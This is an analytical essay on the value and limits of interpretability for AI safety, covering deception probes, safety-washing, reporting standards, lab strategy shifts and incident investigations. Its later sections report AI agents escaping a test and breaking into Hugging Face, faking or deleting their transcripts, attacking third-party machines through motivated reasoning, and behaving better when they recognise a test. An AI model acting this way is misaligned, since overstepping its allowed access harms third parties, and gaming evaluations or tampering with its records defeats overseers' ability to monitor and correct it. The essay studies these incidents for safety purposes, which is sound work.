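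The claim that the model isn't deceptive is stronger still. It would require the 1,000 prompts to cover every situation in which the model might deceive someone. If the model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, there is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 contains the trigger. A model that handles ten million prompts a day would encounter it about 100 times daily. The model might also behave differently during the test if it can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

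A report that a deception probe flagged no responses also needs checking. If the probe's threshold wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, it should flag about ten out of 1,000, and the chance that it flags none is about 1 in 23,000. A lab that reports no flags in 1,000 responses has therefore probably used a stricter threshold, which catches less deception, or a probe that behaves differently on these prompts than on the test set.

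### From paper to filing

The qualifications can disappear one document at a time. The wording in this table is invented.

| Document | What it says about the probe result | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | The licensed claim in full | Nothing |
| Public announcement | "We looked inside the model and found no signs of deception" | The catch rate, the threshold and the number of prompts |
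| Release memo | "Deception audit: passed" | The fact that the audit was a single probe |
| Regulatory filing | "Internal analysis confirms that the system does not deceive users" | The difference between finding no deception and there being none |

This can happen without anyone in the chain lying, as each writer shortens the text for readers who have less time and are less able to check it. The announcement is literally true, and so is the memo if the lab had defined a pass as no flags. Only the filing contains a claim that the test can't support, and its author may never have seen the paper.

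Real documents show the early stages of this process. On 13 November 2026, the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* announced the survey by Barez and colleagues. It kept their general caveat that understanding how models work does not solve AI safety on its own, but left out their warning about false confidence, which is fair for a short news item. The title of Anthropic's blog post on automated alignment research also dropped a qualification, as did one passage in Hendrycks and Hiscott's account of DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders. In none of these cases did a company release a dangerous model because of an overstated finding.

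Barez and colleagues describe a technical example of this false confidence. After safety training, a team picks the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is now safer. But features with harmless descriptions, which the team never examined, may also contribute to deception.

A finding can also go out of date. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, such as combining rotations. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. Such revision is normal in science, but a company that had cited the first explanation in a filing would have needed to correct it within a year or so. Tools can also stop working after release without anyone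 noticing. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector doesn't raise an error when it stops having an effect.

### Safety-washing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a different way of overstating safety, which is to present improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress on safety. A company can do this unintentionally if its safety benchmark mostly measures those capabilities.

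To find out how common such benchmarks are, they combined chat models' results on standard tests, including maths and general knowledge, into one capabilities score. This score was the weighted average that best captured the differences between the models, and it accounted for about 70% of the variance. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capabilities score, with a correlation of 100% meaning the same order and −100% the reverse. Around half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability or with the amount of computation used in training.

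| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 95.5% |
| MT-Bench | Whether answers fit people's preferences | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

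Two of these benchmarks are meant to measure the same property but give very different results. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a share p of the time, the Brier score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. Only the first term measures whether the confidence is accurate. A model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. An overconfident model that is 95% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. The second model looks better because it gets more answers right. RMS calibration error uses only the first term, so it would rank the two correctly.

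Ren and colleagues left out transparency research because it had no well-established benchmarks, so this evidence doesn't directly apply to interpretability. The nearest parallel is that sparse autoencoders trained on random networks scored about as well as those trained on real ones, which also suggests that a good score may not reflect what people think it measures. The usual danger with interpretability is also different, because it comes from people reading too much into a partial finding rather than relabelling a more capable model as a safer one.

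Ren and colleagues' explanation of why safety-washing happens may apply better to interpretability. Researchers tend to treat whatever a safety team publishes as safety work, companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants describe their work in terms that funders like. Ren and colleagues don't measure how strong any of these incentives is.

### Limitations, partial evidence and reporting standards

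Interpretability researchers do publish the limitations of their work, as defenders can fairly point out. Anthropic did so for its attribution graphs, and Cammarata for his audits. But few of Kaur's participants could accurately describe what their tool's charts showed, even with a tutorial. Limitations listed in a technical paper also do little for a decision-maker who reads only a memo about it.

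Partial evidence is also better than none if people give it the right weight. On all three tasks, Bansal's participants did better with an imperfect AI than either they or the AI did alone. They needed only the AI's answer and a number for its confidence, and a longer explanation of its reasons brought no measurable improvement. This suggests that an audit report should give the method's miss rate next to the result, even if the best available estimate is poor.

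Partial evidence does harm when it wrongly changes a decision. Suppose a lab will release a model only if the chance that it contains a deception circuit is below 5%. After the search covered 30% of the model and found no such circuit, the chance is 7.2%, so the lab should wait or run more tests. An executive who takes the result to mean that the model has no deception circuit would release it, and might not have done so without the search.

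Reporting standards could prevent some of these mistakes. Barez and colleagues recommend that every report state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations the team examined, and with which tools. For example, a team should write that it found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. They also want behavioural and adversarial testing alongside any mechanistic analysis. Coverage is hard to state, though, because a figure like the 30% in their example requires measuring how much of a model's computation a team has examined. Even a high percentage could leave out the few features that matter.

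Mahale proposes a standard for regulatory filings. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide high-risk systems will have to file documents describing, among other things, the "general logic" of the system. If a company wanted to use a circuit for this, it would first list all the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each. It would then run the analysis with every combination and use published code to turn each result into a statement. The evidence is fit to file if

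share of analyses that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. At a tolerance of 20%, four in five analyses would have to agree. In Mahale's own test on GPT-2 small, where circuits varied a great deal with the analyst's choices, the most common statement had a share of only 41%.

The regulator wouldn't have to decide which method is right, which makes the standard practical. But analysts can agree on a false statement, for instance if every published method has the same blind spot. The company also writes the list of defensible choices, so it could leave out those that produce awkward answers, and someone outside the company would have to know the field well to notice.

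## What proponents answer, and where the two sides still differ

Better reporting can stop a partial result from misleading people, but it doesn't show that partial results are worth the effort. Some proponents reply that nobody can judge basic science by listing its uses in advance. Others no longer promise assurance and instead present interpretability as one safeguard among several. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shifted their aims this way.

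### Judging science before it has uses

Segerie's 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues against almost all the proposed uses of interpretability. In the top-rated reply, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, calls this the wrong way to reason about new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. He argues that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and that Galileo would have had trouble justifying astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thinks interpretability is clearly the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this is reason enough to do it.

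He adds that alignment researchers reason too much backwards from the outcome they want and look too little for work that gives useful feedback now. Segerie had also worried that interpretability reinforces the idea that people must build dangerous AIs and then align them, rather than make AIs safe by design. Ngo replied that safety by design comes from understanding what happens inside the network.

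Electricity and astronomy come to mind because they paid off. To judge how encouraging they are, we would also have to count the open-ended research programmes that never found a use. Nor do they show how long interpretability would take to pay off, which matters a lot if powerful AI is only a few years away.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* makes a narrower defence. Its author reads Segerie as claiming that interpretability would fail to make AI noticeably safer in the vast majority of possible futures, so one reasonably likely future in which it helps is enough to refute that claim. The author also thinks the field is more advanced than astronomy was when Galileo looked through a primitive telescope. He compares it to early twentieth-century physics, when researchers kept finding new ways to probe atoms but didn't yet know which regularities were fundamental. He concludes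 that the world needs some fundamental interpretability research, but says his argument doesn't show that it is more important than coordination, politics or black-box testing.

Around the turn of 2025, Segerie reviewed his essay and graded its claims. He admitted that he had been too dismissive of the value of understanding models, that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and that he was probably wrong to fear that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish. He still thought people could usually do better without interpretability, though he was no longer confident that this would last. He couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic model. He had called auditing for deception with interpretability "out of reach", but now preferred to say that auditing without it was much simpler.

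His review also mentions a result that fits Ngo's argument. In 2023, Schut and colleagues studied the internals of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and found concepts that skilled human players didn't know. The players could learn them, and their chess improved. Segerie accepts that this would have been hard to do without interpretability, but he expects future general-purpose AIs to teach such concepts directly.

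### Potts on six skeptical positions

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts answers six objections he often hears as a researcher in the field. He wrote the essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised on the next five years of interpretability.

The first objection is that nobody can usefully interpret a good neural network, because a faithful explanation grows with the system until it is too complex to help. This is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's compression argument. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty. That is a fair reason to try, but it doesn't show that interpretability could certify that a network will never do harm, which biologists aren't asked to do for organisms.

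Some engineers also object that AI advances by trying things out and that theory can wait. Potts compares this to an epidemiologist claiming not to need genetics. Others say that interpretability is by definition only analysis. He considers this a dispute about words, since the best techniques also let researchers improve models directly.

Potts lists several such improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for tracing what a network responds to, which helped them find a state-of-the-art image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual transformer design. Potts uses another example against Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the claim that simple methods with more computation eventually beat designs informed by human knowledge. Early transformers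 tracked word order with a scheme that didn't extend well to long texts. Researchers studied why and replaced it with schemes that helped make today's very long inputs possible, which more computation alone would not have done.

Most of these examples made models more capable, not safer, so they also support the worry that interpretability speeds up AI development.

Potts mostly agrees with the skeptics on the last objection, that interpretability isn't helping with safety. His example is the extreme sycophancy that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI detected it from the model's behaviour, traced the causes through what Potts calls free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no circuit or other mechanistic finding gave a warning or helped with the fix. Potts says he would be convinced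 that interpretability can help with safety if it had played a meaningful part, but he has no success story to cite yet.

He defines interpretability differently in these answers. When he credits it with improving models, he includes informal analysis guided by intuition and experiment. By that definition, the free-form analysis of GPT-4o would also be a success for interpretability. If he kept to the narrower definition he seems to use for GPT-4o, he would have to drop some of the improvements on his list.

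Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would pay for a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing and base his near-term assessments on it. He would fund interpretability as a serious long-term investment, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and models face more adversarial situations. He advises the interpretability field to diversify away from AI safety.

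### A smaller claim

Few proponents still defend interpretability as a guarantee. Nanda once thought it had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, but by July 2025 he thought it had a high chance of being a medium one. The page accompanying Wiblin's interview with him suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by if other techniques fill the gaps.

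A more modest claim about interpretability can imply at least as large an expected reduction in risk. Suppose someone used to give interpretability a 2% chance of removing all the risk from deceptive AI, and now gives it a 60% chance of removing 5% of that risk. Their estimate of the expected reduction has risen from 2% to 3%.

Several skeptical arguments are much weaker against the smaller claim that interpretability can catch some problems. A safeguard that does this doesn't have to cover the whole model, find a unique set of features or prove that deception is absent. But it still has to work better than safeguards that take fewer resources, or catch problems they miss, and it can still mislead people who expect too much of it.

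### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda, Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced on 1 December 2025 that their team had given up complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. They now start by choosing a "North Star", an intermediate goal towards making very capable AI go well, and then pick a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. For example, if the North Star is to stop models behaving differently when tested, the task might be to suppress that behaviour in one current model. Researchers first try prompting, probes, steering and reading the chain of thought, and develop more complex methods only if those fail.

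Part of the reason is that models now show reward hacking, hints of scheming and awareness of being tested, so researchers can study behaviours that used to be hypothetical. Most existing interpretability techniques work poorly on these behaviours, which involve large models, long chains of thought and tool use. A model that reasons for a thousand words runs its whole network again for every new piece of text, and each run depends on what the model happened to write earlier, so an explanation of a single run leaves out most of the process.

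The team was also disappointed by its own field. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Looking back, Smith and colleagues say they couldn't tell what a lower but nonzero error meant in practice, and that they learned far more from concrete tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would work better than others on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor. SAEs were useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as the fact that a model represents whether it has information about a person or place.

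The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants people to judge it by what it achieves on tasks. The argument rests partly on timing, because the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values work that would be useful within two to five.

In an appendix, the team considers the objection that it is trading breakthroughs for quick wins, and answers, "We think this might be true!" Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do. They recommend working on an exploratory project for about two weeks before checking whether it can help with any task, because they think researchers find open-ended work so appealing that the field already does too much of it.

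One critic of the announcement, evidently Ngo, commented that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The same comment described much of AI safety as having settled for small improvements and no longer even trying to solve misalignment. Someone replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small improvements, and that they can greatly reduce the risk even if nothing "solves" alignment. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity was also the main driver of AI progress, and so helped create the danger.

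A commenter who was evidently Hendrycks thanked Nanda for being open about the change, since "most people pivot quietly." He also said that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and that the AI safety community should reflect on its "genius worship" of Chris Olah.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers who work with model internals take on extra burdens, but others judge their results against black-box methods that don't have them. Projects then survive by winning that comparison, whether or not they lead to any understanding. The essay says that tools for putting activations into words can fail on both understanding and performance, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the model that writes it may invent thoughts that the model being studied never had. It recommends committing either to understanding the machine or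 to improving the metric.

The DeepMind team also recognises that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception if it reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Its answer is to keep checking whether success on the task would be progress towards the larger goal. This is hard to do in the case of strategic deception because researchers don't have good examples of it.

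### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly been pursuing a long-term effort to understand models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it shifted towards work it expects to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise, which it describes at several levels of abstraction.

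DeepMind's team stressed its disappointment with earlier methods, while Lindsey puts growing demand for interpretability first. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Companies need to investigate such incidents, find the causes and explain them to the public. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation led to its decision, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

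The two teams also work differently. According to Smith and colleagues, Lindsey's group usually picks an interesting behaviour and follows its curiosity, using any tool that seems promising, until it understands the behaviour. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check, but not very helpful along the way. The DeepMind team considers his group unusually successful with this approach and doubts that many others could do the same.

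The new priorities could still contribute to Amodei's 2027 goal, but they don't include the complete inspection that his comparison with an MRI scanner suggested.

### When written reasoning tells less

The case for studying a model's internals depends on what else people can read, such as the model's written reasoning. Nanda told Wiblin that it was remarkable luck that reasoning models think in English, and that developers should be careful not to spoil this.

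A chain of thought can be useful without being a faithful account of the model's computation. Nanda helped with a study in which researchers asked models whether magnesium or aluminium has the higher atomic number, then asked again with the order reversed. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers, and their written reasoning supported each one with selected facts and never mentioned the order. But Nanda thinks perfect faithfulness is too high a standard. For safety, he cares whether a model could do something complicated, like sabotaging code or escaping, without revealing it in the text.

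Lindsey's two examples, Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, suggest that this may be getting easier for models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, also includes opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the capabilities relevant to the risk a model poses.

Proponents argue from this trend that interpretability becomes more useful as chain-of-thought monitoring gets worse, even if interpretability itself doesn't improve. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 5% of dangerous actions, and a probe on the activations misses 40%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 2%, so the probe catches an extra 3 in every 100 dangerous actions. If a newer model writes down less of its reasoning and the monitor misses 30%, together they miss 12%, and the same probe catches an extra 18 in 100.

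So the probe has become six times as valuable, but the lab is worse off. It now misses 12% of dangerous actions with both monitors, when it used to miss 5% with only one. A decline in written reasoning is a reason to invest in interpretability and to trust the whole system less. A lab could instead try to preserve readable reasoning. In his review, Segerie recommends avoiding models that reason in their internal states and favouring ones that reason in text.

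Lindsey's examples show the direction of the change but not its size. Mythos 5.2 can evidently solve some problems without writing out its reasoning, but we can't infer from this how often a model could plan something harmful without writing it down.

### What internals have added in real investigations

The clearest case comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Smith and colleagues, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

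Lindsey's team responded by deriving a steering vector for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracting it while the model took the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The DeepMind team sees this as a case where the evaluation of a frontier model broke and interpretability researchers fixed it. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite the work that had gone into them.

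Ordinary testing had already produced the suspicious score, and the researchers had to suspect evaluation awareness before they could subtract it. Steering added an estimate of what the tests would have found without that awareness, which a release decision needs. The estimate could be too low, because subtracting the vector only partly removed the awareness. It could also be too high, because subtracting the vector might itself cause some of the bad behaviour. Two prompts never differ in just one respect, so the vector probably contains other things too. The DeepMind team calls this a core difficulty of the method. Researchers can check for it by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size and seeing whether the model also misbehaves.

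Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. How the models interpreted the tests' purpose helped explain the gap. Steering could therefore reveal which features of a test change a model's behaviour, but a lab can't assume that a model always behaves worse without evaluation awareness.

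OpenAI lists three approaches to measuring alignment: running fixed sets of tests, watching how models behave in training and in use, and having AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. None of these depends on reading activations. The tests in its GPT-6.2 system cards cover failures such as getting around restrictions, misleading users and taking destructive actions, all defined by what the model does.

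Incident investigations have so far relied mainly on transcripts too. As an example of work his team has invested in, Lindsey cites Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents. Claude models gained access to real organisations' computers during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

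Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts that involved internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. Attribution graphs take a few hours per prompt, so nobody could draw them for that many transcripts.

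The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC World's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally broke its assigned target, tried eight times to leave the task, and then attacked someone else's machine. The model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its written reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned it later, the model described the machine as purpose-built for the test in 79% of its answers. In the other 21%, it accepted that the machine was real but assumed that the test covered it.

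Lindsey has in mind questions like whether the model really believed this. A model that had talked itself into a convenient belief might write much the same text as one that had made an honest mistake, and its activations might help tell the two apart. But the findings that SC World reports came from reading the model's reasoning and questioning the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three incidents known at the time, and a separate one at the UK AI Security Institute, partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards.

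The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how hard it can be to examine a model's internals after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the platform. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Without the model, nobody can recompute its activations. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51.

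OpenAI said that its usual monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that monitoring wasn't running. This supports the skeptics, since reading the text would apparently have been enough to give warning. In the proponents' favor, METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful fakes. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones. Henry concludes that people should monitor written reasoning and also develop ways to read the computation behind it.

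### The remaining disagreements

Proponents and skeptics now agree that current tools can't certify a model as safe. They still disagree about these questions:

1. Can anyone reverse-engineer a frontier model almost completely? Cammarata thinks the outlook is far better than he had feared, because neurons are mostly readable. The DeepMind team considers the goal far out of reach but doesn't rule it out. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the complexity of large models makes it a misguided aim.

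2. How much research should be open-ended? Ngo thinks that breakthroughs depend on curiosity and that planning backwards from uses drives it out. Potts wants more deep theory, and also more work that improves models. The DeepMind team wants some researchers to pursue basic science but would move the next one to practical tasks.

3. Does success on a practical task show that researchers understand a model? For the DeepMind team, it is the best protection against fooling themselves. Lindsey uses it mainly as a final check. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the pursuit of such success will crowd out understanding.

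4. Do internals add enough to what people can learn from outputs and written reasoning? Lindsey says that present-day safety work increasingly needs them. Segerie, around the turn of 2025, knew of no realistic case where mechanistic methods did better. Nanda would try the simplest method first each time, and expects that internals will sometimes be necessary.

5. Will readings of a model's internals remain reliable when models are much more capable? Segerie suspects that today's brittle techniques won't last long against a superintelligence. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* is more hopeful, because it considers ordinary training unlikely to produce a network that can hide deception from every inspection. Its author adds that a trustworthy advanced AI with access to the training process could vouch for a much smaller model. That moves the problem to the trustworthy AI,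 which somebody would have to check first.

6. Could partial success do more harm than good? Segerie still worries about a false sense of control. He quotes the researcher Stephen Casper, who says that at least one policy memo dismissed AI safety advocates on the grounds that mechanistic interpretability had been solved. Segerie also thinks that enough coordination between people would prevent catastrophe, whereas no amount of interpretability would. Ngo opposes holding back useful work because of how other people might respond to it.

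7. Does the field have too many people? Here the line doesn't run between the two camps. Segerie thinks that too many junior researchers choose interpretability, and Ngo agrees that people are probably overweighting it. Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, also considers it probably too popular compared with other alignment research, though he says it still needs people. Potts would like to recruit more of his smartest colleagues.
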